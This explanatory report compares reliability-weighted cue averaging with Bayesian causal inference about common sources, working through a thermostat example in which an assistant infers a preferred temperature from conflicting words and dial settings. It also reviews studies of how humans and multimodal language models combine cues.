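# Averaging cues by reliability or inferring separate sources when words and actions conflict

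## Cues, sources and two explanations of disagreement

Cue combination means using several pieces of evidence to estimate something hidden. A person locates a barking dog by eye and by ear, and works out what a friend wants from what the friend says and does. In the late nineteenth century, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference of this kind (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007, *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*). Psychologists and neuroscientists have since expressed this idea mathematically. They work mostly with sights, sounds and touch, but *Causal inference in sensorimotor integration* (Körding and Tenenbaum) suggests that combining cues may matter just as much for judging a social situation.

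A cue is a piece of evidence about a hidden quantity, and its source is the hidden state of the world or of a person that produced it. Cues often disagree, and two families of models handle the disagreement differently. One averages the cues, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The other first infers whether the cues come from the same source. An audience hears a ventriloquist's voice come from the puppet because the moving mouth and the speech seem to have one source, and the illusion would fail if the puppet sat at the far end of the hall.

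### The thermostat example

A person tells an assistant that they would like the living room at 20 degrees Celsius, then turns the thermostat to 22. The assistant will control the heating from now on and has to infer the temperature the person wants, which is the hidden quantity. It has two cues, the person's words and the thermostat setting, and they differ by 2 degrees.

A cue's error is the difference between what the cue indicates and the true value of its source. If the person would be most comfortable at 21 degrees but says 20, the stated temperature is one degree too low. Errors vary from one occasion to the next. Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022) call this variation noise in *Bayesian models of perception and action*, and compare it to measuring a stick 89.0 centimetres long and getting 89.5, then 88.1, then 88.9.

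Most models of cue combination assume that errors follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve where small errors are common and large ones quickly become rare. The usual justification is that many small influences add up to a single error. For example, someone naming a temperature might round to a familiar number, misremember how warm 20 degrees felt last winter and forget that they are wearing a thick jumper. The standard deviation (SD) measures the width of the curve. About two thirds of errors are smaller than one SD, and about 95% are smaller than two. The variance is the SD squared, and reliability, sometimes called precision, is one divided by the variance.

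In the example, the words have an error SD of 1 degree and the dial settings have an error SD of 2 degrees. The variances are therefore 1 and 4, so the words are four times as reliable as the settings. Neither cue is biased. Someone who thinks actions are more reliable than words could swap the two SDs, and the same mathematics would apply.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Before any cue arrives, the assistant already knows that few people want a living room at 12 degrees or at 30. The prior represents this knowledge as a probability for each possible preferred temperature.

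Then the person sets the dial to 22. For each candidate temperature, the assistant can ask how probable a setting of 22 would be if the person wanted that temperature. It is fairly probable if the person wants 21 and very improbable if the person wants 14. These probabilities, taken across all the candidates, make up the likelihood. Each is the probability of the setting given a preference, which is easy to confuse with the probability of a preference given the setting, such as the probability that the person wants 21 given a setting of 22. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011) point out in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* that the likelihood's values across the candidates need not add up to one.

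To turn the likelihood into a probability for each preference, the assistant multiplies it by the prior and rescales the results so that they total one. The outcome is the posterior, and the procedure is Bayes' rule:

p(s | a) ∝ p(s) × p(a | s)

Here s is the preferred temperature and a is the dial setting (the action). The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The narrower the posterior, the more certain the assistant is about the preferred temperature.

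### Why independent cues multiply

With two cues, the assistant needs the probability of getting both of them, for each candidate temperature. Write w for the temperature the person names. The rules of probability always allow this step:

p(w, a | s) = p(w | s) × p(a | w, s)

The last factor is the probability of the setting given both the preference and the words. Suppose that, for a person whose preference is already known, the words give no further help in predicting the setting. Then w drops out of the last factor, and Bayes' rule becomes a product of the prior and two separate likelihoods:

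p(s | w, a) ∝ p(s) × p(w | s) × p(a | s)

For example, suppose 100 people all want 21 degrees, 20 of them say "20", and one in five turns the dial to 22 regardless of what they said. Four of the 100 will then do both, which is one fifth of one fifth.

Statisticians call this assumption conditional independence. Ma and colleagues show how it differs from plain independence with the example of ice cream sales and homicides. Both rise on hot days, so they are correlated across a year, but among days of equal temperature, knowing the sales does not help predict the homicides. Words and dial settings are also correlated across a population, because people who like warm rooms name high numbers and choose high settings. The assumption is only that their errors are independent for a given preference. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) gives the same condition for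 any structure in which one cause has two effects, and treats cue combination as inferring that cause.

Ma and colleagues find the assumption easier to justify for cues from two different senses than for two cues from the same sense. It is harder to justify for words and actions, since they come from one person at nearly the same moment. Someone who has just come in from the snow may ask for more warmth than they will want in an hour, and turn the dial too high for the same reason. Someone who has said "20" may set the dial to 20 to look consistent.

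Misreading the display could also affect both cues. Pritoni, Meier and colleagues (2015), in *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats*, checked survey answers against photographs respondents took of their own thermostats. They concluded that more than 20% had mistaken the target setting for the current room temperature, but this figure is rough because only 30 photographs were usable. A person who confuses the two numbers could name the wrong temperature and then choose a setting to match it.

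When errors share a cause in this way, multiplying the likelihoods counts the shared part twice and makes the assistant too confident. The assistant should instead model the correlation. Landy and colleagues note that when normal errors are correlated, the best estimate is still a weighted average, but the weights must account for the correlation.

### One source with errors, or two sources

The discrepancy between two cues is the distance between the values they indicate. One explanation is that the person has a single preferred temperature and at least one cue differs from it. For example, they may want 21, say 20 and turn the dial to 22. The other explanation is that the words and the setting have different sources. The person may want the room to settle at 20 but turn the dial to 25 because they are cold now and want heat quickly. The setting then comes from their wish for fast heat,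 so it carries little information about the temperature they want to live in.

Research on thermostats provides evidence for this second explanation. Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents for *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* and found two folk theories of how a thermostat works. People with the feedback theory believe, roughly correctly, that it switches the furnace on and off to hold a chosen temperature. People with the valve theory believe that the dial works like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting produces heat faster. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory. One interviewee with the valve theory, a well-educated man in his thirties called Bill, said that when he felt cold he might turn the thermostat up high and turn it down again after a while.

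Later studies found similar results. In the survey by Pritoni and colleagues, 39% of 192 American respondents believed that a higher setting heats a house faster. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* (Aragon, James and Gauthier, 2022) examined a year of radiator settings from 47 flats. About half the households adjusted their controls consistently with how the controls work. Roughly a quarter hardly touched them, and another quarter followed strategies of their own.

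None of this evidence gives the probability that a particular setting has its own source. Kempton's detailed thermostat interviews included only 12 people, the survey covered beliefs, and the flats all belonged to one care home. Beliefs also translate imperfectly into behaviour, since a person with the wrong theory of thermostats can still set the right temperature. Bill, for example, told Kempton that turning the dial up high seemed sinful, and that he felt he ought to choose the setting he would eventually find comfortable and put up with the cold until then.

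Körding and colleagues express the two explanations as two ways in which a pair of cues can arise. If the cues share one source, there is a single underlying value, and each cue equals that value plus its own independent error. If they have separate sources, there are two unrelated values, each drawn from the prior, and each cue equals its own value plus an error. The common-source prior, or p_common, is the probability, before anyone compares the cues, that they share a source. Körding and Tenenbaum expect it to vary with the delay between the cues and with their context. By the same reasoning, an assistant should use a higher p_common when a person chooses a setting seconds after speaking than when they choose it the next morning.

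Each explanation calls for a different estimate. If the cues share a source, the assistant should combine them. If they don't, it should estimate each source using only that source's cue and the prior, which is called segregation. Forced fusion means combining cues on the assumption that they always share a source, however much they differ. Standard reliability weighting makes this assumption, as Ghosh and Butler (2026) observe in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, so it cannot explain why people stop integrating cues that are far apart in space or time.

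A large discrepancy counts against a single source because it would require large errors, which are very rare if errors are normally distributed. A small discrepancy does not prove a single source, since someone who turns up the dial purely to get warm may happen to stop at 20.

Landy and colleagues write that a discrepant cue may be an unusually noisy sample, but that it more often rests on a mistaken assumption. For example, people see an ellipse as a circle tilted in depth. If the object really is an ellipse, their estimate of its tilt will be wrong however precisely the eye measures the shape.

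Bill's thermostat fits this description too. The assistant assumes that a setting equals the preferred temperature plus a random error, which is false for Bill. Misspecification is an error in the assumed relation between a hidden quantity and the evidence it produces. The assistant could treat the setting as having a separate source, or it could keep one source and correct the relation, for instance by expecting cold people to set the dial several degrees above the temperature they want. Correcting the relation is harder to get right, but it preserves whatever information the setting holds about the preference.

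### What "causal inference" means here

In research on perception, and in the rest of this report, causal inference means inferring whether cues share one source. Perception researchers usually say "common cause" rather than "common source", the term used here. In economics, medicine and much of statistics, causal inference means estimating what an intervention changes, for example by installing smart thermostats in randomly chosen homes and comparing their energy use with that of other homes.

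*Cause-effect perception in an object place task* separates two easily confused problems: finding the structure that generated the cues, and estimating the hidden quantity from them. The answer to the first affects how an observer should handle the second. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* emphasises that the model gives a graded belief in a common source. An assistant might put the probability of one source at 0.7 and take into account both that possibility and the possibility of separate sources.

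Inferring that there are probably two sources also does not identify the second one, which could be impatience, a guest who feels the cold or something else. It does not determine which cue the assistant should act on either. *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* extends the model beyond flashes and beeps to the signals an observer receives from another person. Those signals are still sights and sounds, so applying the model to the wishes people state and the wishes they act on is a further step.

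### Three cases

Three versions of the thermostat example differ only in how far apart the cues are. The error SDs stay at 1 degree for words and 2 degrees for actions.

| Case | Words | Dial setting | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/22 | 20 °C | 22 °C | 2 degrees |
| 19/23 | 19 °C | 23 °C | 4 degrees |
| 17/25 | 17 °C | 25 °C | 8 degrees |

All these numbers, including the SDs, are invented for illustration. The midpoint between the cues is 21 degrees in every case, so only the discrepancy changes. In the 20/22 case, ordinary errors around one preferred temperature could easily produce both cues. In the 17/25 case, no single temperature is close to both.

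## How reliability-weighted averaging works

If the assistant assumes that the person's words and the dial setting come from one preferred temperature, it can multiply the two likelihoods. When the errors are normally distributed, the result is an average that gives more weight to the more reliable cue.

### Deriving the weights

The likelihood for the words peaks at the temperature the person named and falls away on both sides. Leaving out constants, its formula is

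p(w | s) ∝ exp(−½ r_w (s − w)²)

Here r_w is the reliability of the words, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The likelihood for the dial setting has the same form, with a in place of w and its own reliability, r_a. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the product of the two likelihoods depends on this sum:

r_w (s − w)² + r_a (s − a)²

A candidate temperature far from both cues makes the sum large and the product small. Collecting the terms that contain s turns the sum into

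(r_w + r_a)(s − m)² + (w − a)² / (σ_w² + σ_a²)

where m = (r_w w + r_a a) / (r_w + r_a), and σ_w² and σ_a² are the two error variances.

The second part does not contain s. It is the same for every candidate temperature, so it cancels when the assistant rescales the posterior to total one. The first part describes another normal distribution, centred on m. Each cue's weight in m is its reliability divided by the total reliability. The reliability of the combined estimate is r_w + r_a, so its variance is

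1 / (r_w + r_a) = σ_w² σ_a² / (σ_w² + σ_a²)

This variance is always smaller than that of either cue, because a second cue can only add to the total reliability.

The derivation uses a flat prior, which makes every temperature equally probable before the cues arrive. A normal prior would enter the sum just as a cue does, pulling the estimate towards its mean with a weight that depends on its reliability.

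### The thermostat averages

The words have a variance of 1 and the dial settings have a variance of 4, so their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25. These add up to 1.25, so the words get a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the dial settings get 0.2. The combined estimate has a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8, or an SD of 0.89 degrees.

| Case | Calculation | Estimate | SD | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/22 | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 22 | 20.4 °C | 0.89 | 18.6 to 22.2 °C |
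| 19/23 | 0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 23 | 19.8 °C | 0.89 | 18.0 to 21.6 °C |
| 17/25 | 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 25 | 18.6 °C | 0.89 | 16.8 to 20.4 °C |

The estimate falls from case to case because the words fall and they carry most of the weight.

Averaging two cues with the wrong weights can produce more error than using the better cue alone. The error variance of a weighted average is the sum of each cue's variance times the square of its weight. If the words have a variance of 1 and the dial has a variance of 4, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. Equal weights give 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is worse than relying on the words alone.

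### Why the stated certainty never falls

The SD is the same in all three cases, so the assistant's estimate is exactly as certain when the person says "17" and sets the dial to 25 as when they say "20" and choose 22. Most people would find this odd, because if both cues came from one preference, they would differ by 8 degrees or more only about once in 3,000 occasions.

The discrepancy between the two cues appears only in the part of the derivation that cancels. That part measures how badly a single source explains the cues. Forced fusion already assumes a single source, so it discards that part.

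The same conclusion follows from the errors. The discrepancy is the dial's error minus the words' error, and the estimate's error is 0.8 times the words' error plus 0.2 times the dial's. An error that makes the words too high lowers the discrepancy and raises the estimate, while one that makes the dial too high raises both. With these weights the two effects cancel (−0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0), so the discrepancy and the estimate's error are uncorrelated. If the errors are normally distributed, the assistant therefore learns nothing from the discrepancy about how far the estimate is from the truth.

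All of this assumes that the assistant knows the SDs and is right that they apply. An assistant unsure of them would take an 8-degree discrepancy as a sign that the errors are larger than it thought, and would widen its posterior.

### Predicting two-cue judgements from single-cue thresholds

Experimenters measure the SD of a person's errors through repeated judgements. They might show someone two bars in turn, ask whether the second is taller, and repeat this many times with different heights. The proportion of "taller" answers, plotted against the actual difference in height, forms an S-shaped curve, which is steeper for more precise observers. Experimenters summarise the steepness with the discrimination threshold, the difference in height that the person can detect at a set success rate. This threshold is proportional to the SD.

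Once the experimenters have a person's threshold for each cue alone, they can use the formula for the weights to predict where the combined judgement should fall when the cues differ slightly, and the formula for the variance to predict what the threshold should be with both cues. Neither prediction needs any data from the two-cue trials.

Ernst and Banks ran the best-known test of this kind in 2002. Four people judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 millimetres tall, which they saw through stereo glasses, felt between finger and thumb, or both. Motorised devices simulated the bar by pushing back against the fingers, so its felt height could differ from its seen height. The experimenters also added noise to the picture at random from trial to trial.

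The threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height by touch alone, and by sight alone it ranged from 4% with a clean picture to 20% with the noisiest one. Reliability is proportional to one divided by the threshold squared, so sight should get a weight of about 0.82 with the clean picture and 0.15 with the noisiest. To measure the actual weights, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights differ by 3 or 6 millimetres and found which ordinary bar seemed equally tall. For example, if a bar with a seen height of 58 millimetres and a felt height of 52 matches an ordinary bar of 57, sight has a weight of 5/6. The measured weights and the thresholds with both cues closely followed the predictions. Each bar was present for only one second, so people must have adjusted their weights within that time.

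Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, applied the method to sight and sound. Their observers saw a blurred blob of light, heard a click, or both, and judged which of two successive presentations was further to the left. The standard deviation of their errors was about 6 degrees of visual angle for the click, and ranged from about 1 degree for the smallest blob to about 20 for the largest. In some trials the researchers moved the blob and the click up to 5 degrees each in opposite directions.

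With small blobs, people placed the combined event near the light, as in ordinary ventriloquism. With very large blobs they placed it near the sound, and with medium ones roughly in the middle. Reliability weighting predicts all three results, whereas the older explanation that vision simply captures sound cannot account for the reversal.

The variance prediction is harder to test, because combining two equally reliable cues reduces the SD by a factor of only √2, or about 1.414. Alais and Burr therefore chose the blob whose reliability was closest to the click's for each of six observers. Thresholds with both cues were lower than the average single-cue threshold by a factor of 1.425. The group average showed a clear gain over the better single cue, but for most individuals the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

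The variance test is needed because a person's answers can match the predicted weights even if they never average the cues. Someone might rely entirely on the words on 80% of occasions and entirely on the dial on the other 20%, a strategy researchers call cue switching. Their average answer would match the weighted average, but even with no systematic discrepancy between the cues, their error variance would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, twice what it would be if they combined the cues every time.

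### Why the tests used small discrepancies

An experiment that tests the averaging rule has to keep participants believing that the cues share a source. Ernst and Banks never let the seen and felt heights differ by more than 11%, and none of the four participants noticed a conflict. Alais and Burr encouraged the belief by asking their observers to imagine a ball hitting the screen.

With the clean picture, the largest discrepancy Ernst and Banks used was about 1.6 times the SD of the discrepancies that the two cues' errors would produce by chance. On the same scale, the discrepancy is 1.8 in the 19/23 thermostat case and 3.6 in the 17/25 case. The classic results therefore support averaging in cases like 20/22 and perhaps 19/23, but they include no discrepancy as large as the one in 17/25. Ernst and Banks expected that people might discount one sense if the difference were larger, and later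 experiments confirmed that fusion breaks down.

Changes in weight also don't show which family of models is right. In *Decoding self-motion*, a review of how people sense their own movement, Sun, Chen and Zeng (2026) point out that models with a fixed common source predict that people will favour the more reliable cue. Causal inference is compatible with the same pattern, so researchers need other evidence to tell the two apart.

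### Evidence against optimal weighting in people

Some researchers found that people departed from the rule even when the cues differed only slightly. In 2003, Battaglia and colleagues reported that people using sight and sound to locate something gave vision more weight than its reliability justified. They suggested that people draw on a lifetime of experience in which vision has usually been the better guide to location.

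Alais and Burr replied that the earlier experiment had always displaced the sight and the sound in the same directions, so participants could have adapted to the offset. It also did not report the two-cue thresholds, which they considered the stricter test. But they acknowledged that their own observers had trained extensively on the sound task, which may have taught them to rely on their hearing.

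In a larger replication, *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) registered their plan in advance and tested 36 people without that extensive training. ("Maximum likelihood estimation" is the standard name for reliability weighting with a flat prior.) They adjusted the blob for each participant until sight and sound were equally reliable, and told participants that each flash and noise came from someone hitting the back of the screen with a metal stick. The variance fell as the rule predicts, but participants gave vision significantly more weight than predicted.

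These two findings are compatible because the combined variance changes very little near the best weights. If two cues each have a variance of 1, equal weights give a combined variance of 0.50, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.52. Few experiments could detect that difference. Simulations by Meijer and colleagues confirmed that standard methods detect errors in the weights more easily than errors in the variance. So the variance test can rule out cue switching, but it is a poor test of whether the weights are exactly right. Meijer and colleagues suggested that participants might have given vision extra weight because they were not certain that the two signals had one source.

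In *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019) found that a second cue improved judgements of location and of how fast a series of flashes and sounds repeated, but by less than the rule predicts. They note that people could benefit slightly from having two separate estimates to draw on, without merging them.

The largest shortfall from the predicted improvement appears in *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*. Participants judged the direction in which they were moving from visual motion, from their sense of balance, or from both, and chose when to answer. No participant had a significantly lower threshold with both cues than with the better single cue. At the clearest level of visual motion, all but one did significantly worse with both cues than with vision alone. Earlier experiments with a fixed viewing time had found the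 predicted improvement. The paper argues that performance was still optimal when response time is considered along with accuracy. Someone who uses the second cue to answer sooner gives up some of the accuracy it could have provided, and a threshold measures only accuracy.

When people fail to combine cues optimally, the more likely reason is sometimes that the assumption of a single source doesn't hold. *Amputees but not healthy subjects optimally integrate non-spatially matched visuo-tactile stimuli* reports that healthy people failed to combine sight and touch optimally when the two were in different places. A healthy person has good reason to think that a touch in one place and a sight in another are separate events.

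Reliability weighting is a good first approximation to how people combine closely matching cues. When people locate sights and sounds, the clearest deviation is that they give vision extra weight. If one source produced both cues and the assistant has their SDs, its best weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, whatever weights people use.

### BayesBench and language models

The same method works on AI systems, since it needs only their answers. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) built a benchmark called BayesBench and used it to test nine large language models that accept images and text. In three tasks, the models received text, an image or both, and estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, or the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. In a fourth, text-only task, they estimated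 from a transcript how long a conversation had lasted. The prompts asked for a number without any written reasoning.

For each model, Ma, Wang and Fountas measured how much its answers varied with text alone and with images alone. They calculated reliability weights from these variances and used them to average the single-cue answers. This average was the baseline for the model's answers when it had both inputs. A stricter baseline first used the true values to correct each cue's bias and also allowed for correlated errors. For comparison, the researchers tried equal weights and weights fitted to the model's answers.

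GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined its cues poorly. On the path task, its error with the text description was about 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range, and its error with the image was about 20%. An error 20 times as large means a reliability roughly 400 times lower, so the image should have had a weight of about 0.25%. GPT-5 Mini gave the image far too much weight. Its answers with both inputs were less accurate than the weighted average, or even the text description alone, would have been.

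In all three tasks that offered both text and an image, Llama-4 Maverick made its smallest errors when it had both, and those errors were smaller than a reliability-weighted average of its single-cue answers would have produced. This is possible because that average is the best linear combination of two finished estimates, while a model that has the text and the image together can also use the text to interpret an unclear part of the image, for example. Ma, Wang and Fountas found that a flexible non-linear method predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers better than any weighted average, though they did not identify what the model was doing.

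Many of the models also relied less on the image when the researchers blurred it in the line-length task, as the rule requires. So they often adjusted in the right direction, and GPT-5 Mini's problem was how much it adjusted.

### Newer models and open conflict

In BayesBench, the text and the image always described the same line or path, so any discrepancy came from the model's misreading. Several studies from 2026 tested models, mainly small open ones, on text and images that clearly contradicted each other.

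Most of these studies offered two possible answers instead of a scale. They measured evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable one answer is than the other, so that cues could be combined by adding log-odds instead of multiplying likelihoods. A blurred image already contributes log-odds closer to zero than a sharp one does, so an ideal observer gives each cue a weight of 1.

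Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested four models on 2,765 conflicts between text and images, such as a passage describing a grey sky paired with a photograph of a blue one. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages at random, then measured each model's preference with the text alone, the image alone and both. Adding the contributions of the text and image, with a fitted weight for each, explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences when given both. Adding them without fitted weights explained 48% to 72%, and using only the input the model was more confident about explained 45% to 61%.

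The models were therefore blending evidence from text and images, with a bias towards one or the other that varied by model. Two of them gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight they gave images, but could still follow the text, because a passage that states the answer provides stronger evidence than a picture that the model has to interpret. Barua and colleagues also tried letting the influence of one input depend on the strength of the other, but the predictions were barely better than those from a simple sum with fixed weights.

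In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) compared four open models directly with the ideal weights by showing them an image together with a document that contradicted it. The ideal weight for each input is 1 if the two are independent. The models' weights were 0.59 to 0.90 for images and 0.61 to 0.78 for text, so the evidence moved them less than it ideally would have. Two models favoured the text, one favoured the image and one was nearly balanced. The disagreement itself might have made the models more cautious, but this can't be checked because the study didn't measure weights for pairs that agreed.

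*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six vision-language models, which ranked their cues correctly by reliability but gave the image less weight than an ideal observer would. The size of the shortfall depends on the error distribution assumed for the text, and the weights changed with the wording of the prompt. In related experiments with simulated robots, one family of control models learned to completely ignore a cue that was redundant during training, which is a more serious failure than giving it the wrong weight.

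In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) made either the text or the image progressively harder to read. When a chart contradicted a written report, all six open models and two larger commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, shifted more when the chart became less legible than when the report did. When a typed arithmetic problem conflicted with one shown as a picture, five of the six open models shifted more when the typed text became less legible than when the picture did. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy, so legibility alone does not explain how much the models relied on each input.

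In the arithmetic test, the text and the picture contained two unrelated problems. If one answer is 18 and the other is 3, a weighted average of them answers neither problem. The prompt still required a single answer, and Ghosh and colleagues did not test whether the models detected the conflict between the two inputs.

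## How causal inference decides whether cues share a source

An observer can avoid averaging the answers to two different problems by first estimating how likely the cues are to share a source. Körding and colleagues built a model for this, which describes how pairs of cues arise and uses that description to calculate what probably produced a given pair. They wrote it for sights and sounds that may come from different positions, but the same steps work for the thermostat.

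### How a pair of cues arises

The model generates cues in three steps.

1. Choose the number of sources. There is one with probability p_common, and otherwise there are two.
2. Draw the temperatures. With one source, draw a single temperature from the prior, and let both cues refer to it. With two sources, draw two temperatures from the prior, independently of each other.
3. Add the errors. The words equal their source plus a random error, and the dial setting equals its source plus a separate random error.

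The errors still have SDs of 1 degree for words and 2 degrees for actions. The assistant also needs a prior over preferred temperatures and a value for p_common. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 21 degrees and an SD of 3, so about 95% of preferred temperatures lie between 15 and 27. Suppose p_common is 0.8, meaning that before comparing the cues, the assistant expects words and dial to express the same preference four times out of five. These numbers are invented too.

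Körding and colleagues could use a single p_common because their experiments kept the timing and context of the cues constant. They also show that steps 1 and 2 are equivalent to one prior over pairs of positions, with extra probability on pairs of equal positions.

Step 2 describes someone like Bill only roughly. He usually chooses a high setting because he wants quick heat, so the prior for the second source should have a higher mean. Raising that mean to 24 degrees changes little here. In the 19/23 case, for example, it lowers the probability of a common source from 0.64 to 0.61.

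### How well each explanation predicts the cues

The assistant sees only the words and the dial setting, so it has to work backward through the three steps. It first calculates how probable this pair of cues would be if they came from one source, and how probable if they came from two.

With one source, every possible temperature s could have produced the pair. The assistant multiplies the two likelihoods for each s, weights the result by the prior probability of s, and adds up the results:

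p(w, a | one source) = ∫ p(w | s) p(a | s) p(s) ds

When all three distributions are normal, the integral has an exact solution. Write μ for the mean of the prior, σ_p for its SD, and D for σ_w²σ_a² + σ_w²σ_p² + σ_a²σ_p². Then

p(w, a | one source) = 1/(2π√D) × exp(−½ [(w − a)²σ_p² + (w − μ)²σ_a² + (a − μ)²σ_w²] / D)

The first term in the square brackets contains the discrepancy, w − a, which cancelled under forced fusion. The discrepancy matters now because the assistant is comparing two explanations, and only one of them requires the cues to be close together.

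With two sources, the words and the setting are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Each cue varies around the prior mean for two reasons: people want different temperatures, and cues contain errors. The two variances add up:

p(w, a | two sources) = 1/(2π√((σ_w² + σ_p²)(σ_a² + σ_p²))) × exp(−½ [(w − μ)²/(σ_w² + σ_p²) + (a − μ)²/(σ_a² + σ_p²)])

This formula has no w − a term. Two unrelated temperatures may be close together or far apart, so the result depends only on how unusual each one is.

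### The probability of a common source

Bayes' rule combines these two likelihoods with p_common:

P(one source | w, a) = p_common × p(w, a | one source) / [p_common × p(w, a | one source) + (1 − p_common) × p(w, a | two sources)]

The Bayes factor is the first likelihood divided by the second. It measures how many times more probable the cues are if they come from one source than if they come from two. Values above 1 favour a common source.

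| Case | Likelihood, one source | Likelihood, two sources | Bayes factor | Probability of a common source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/22 | 0.0150 | 0.0128 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| 19/23 | 0.0043 | 0.0098 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 17/25 | 0.00003 | 0.0034 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

In the 20/22 case, the cues raise the assistant's probability of one source only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82. In the 19/23 case, the cues are more than twice as probable with two sources, but the assistant started out fairly confident of one source, so one source is still more probable. In the 17/25 case, the cues are about 120 times as probable with two sources, which far outweighs the prior.

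When two cues lie symmetrically around 21 degrees, the evidence favours a common source if the gap between them is below about 2.4 degrees. Because the assistant's prior probability of a common source (p_common) is 0.8, its posterior probability stays above 0.5 until the gap reaches about 4.8 degrees.

The probability of a common source depends on the cues' positions as well as the gap between them. It is 0.87 if the person says "21" and sets the dial to 21, but 0.94 if they say "26" and set it to 26. Many people want about 21 degrees, so two unrelated wishes are more likely to coincide there than at 26.

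### What the assistant infers about the person's wishes

The assistant now needs an estimate for each explanation. Zhu, Beierholm and Shams (2024), in *BCI Toolbox*, a free software package for fitting the model to data, give the formulas. With one source, the estimate is an average of the words, the setting and the prior mean, weighted by reliability:

ŝ_one = (w/σ_w² + a/σ_a² + μ/σ_p²) / (1/σ_w² + 1/σ_a² + 1/σ_p²)

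In the thermostat example, the weights are 0.73 for the words, 0.18 for the setting and 0.08 for the prior mean. With two sources, the estimate of the temperature behind the actions leaves out the words:

ŝ_a,two = (a/σ_a² + μ/σ_p²) / (1/σ_a² + 1/σ_p²)

This gives the setting a weight of 0.69 and the prior mean a weight of 0.31, so for a setting of 25 degrees, the estimated source is 23.8 degrees. The estimate is below the setting because settings that high are often partly due to error.

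Model averaging combines the two estimates according to how probable each explanation is:

ŝ_a = P(one source | w, a) × ŝ_one + P(two sources | w, a) × ŝ_a,two

The next table gives the results for the temperature behind the actions. The difference between the segregated estimate and the model average shows how far the words shift the estimate.

| Case | If one source | If two sources | Model average | Pull of the words |
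|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/22 | 20.4 °C | 21.7 °C | 20.7 °C | 1.0 degrees |
| 19/23 | 19.9 °C | 22.4 °C | 20.8 °C | 1.6 degrees |
| 17/25 | 18.8 °C | 23.8 °C | 23.6 °C | 0.2 degrees |

The words' pull on the estimate grows until the gap between words and actions reaches about 4 degrees, then shrinks, falling to 0.9 at 6 degrees. A wider gap gives the words further to pull the estimate, but it also makes the assistant less convinced that they are relevant, and this second effect is stronger beyond about 4 degrees. Under forced fusion, the pull keeps growing in proportion to the gap.

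The assistant can estimate the temperature behind the words in the same way, and gets 20.4, 19.6 and 17.4 degrees in the three cases. In the 19/23 case, it believes that one preference probably produced both cues, but still estimates 19.6 degrees for the words and 20.8 for the actions. The two estimates would be equal if the assistant were certain of a common source, but it allows a 36% chance that there are two sources.

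Unlike under forced fusion, the assistant's certainty depends on the discrepancy between words and actions. The standard deviation for the temperature behind the actions is 1.1 degrees when the words indicate 20 and the setting is 22, 1.7 for 19 and 23, and 2.2 for 18 and 24. It falls to 1.9 for 17 and 25, where the assistant has less doubt about the number of sources.

Each of the two conditional estimates uses fixed weights, but the probability used to mix them changes with the cues, so the final estimate is not a fixed-weight average of the cues. Körding and colleagues conclude that measuring cue weights alone, as the classic experiments did, can't fully describe such an observer.

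### Why reliability changes the meaning of a gap

A single source can easily produce a 4-degree gap between two vague cues, but it is unlikely to produce the same gap between two precise ones. Sun and colleagues make this point about vision and the sense of balance. In the model, reliability therefore sets the weight of each cue if there is one source, and also affects how strongly a discrepancy counts as evidence against a single source.

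The next table shows the probability of a common source when both error SDs are half or double their usual values.

| Error SDs (words, actions) | 21/21 | 20/22 | 19/23 | 17/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 degree | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 1 and 2 degrees | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 4 degrees | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Halving the SDs reduces the probability in the 19/23 case from 0.64 to 0.03. Agreement between precise cues is also stronger evidence of a shared source, as the first column shows, because unrelated cues would rarely match so closely. With the largest SDs, the evidence is so weak that the probability stays near the prior value of 0.8 unless the gap is very large. These figures depend on normally distributed errors. If large errors were more common, the probability would fall more slowly.

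The width of the prior matters for a similar reason. If preferred temperatures had an SD of 10 degrees instead of 3, two unrelated preferences would usually be much further apart than 4 degrees, and the probability of a common source in the 19/23 case would rise to 0.79. A completely flat prior, harmless when the assistant only averages, would make the Bayes factor in favor of a common source infinite however far apart the cues are. Anyone using the model therefore has to specify how preferences from unrelated sources would be distributed.

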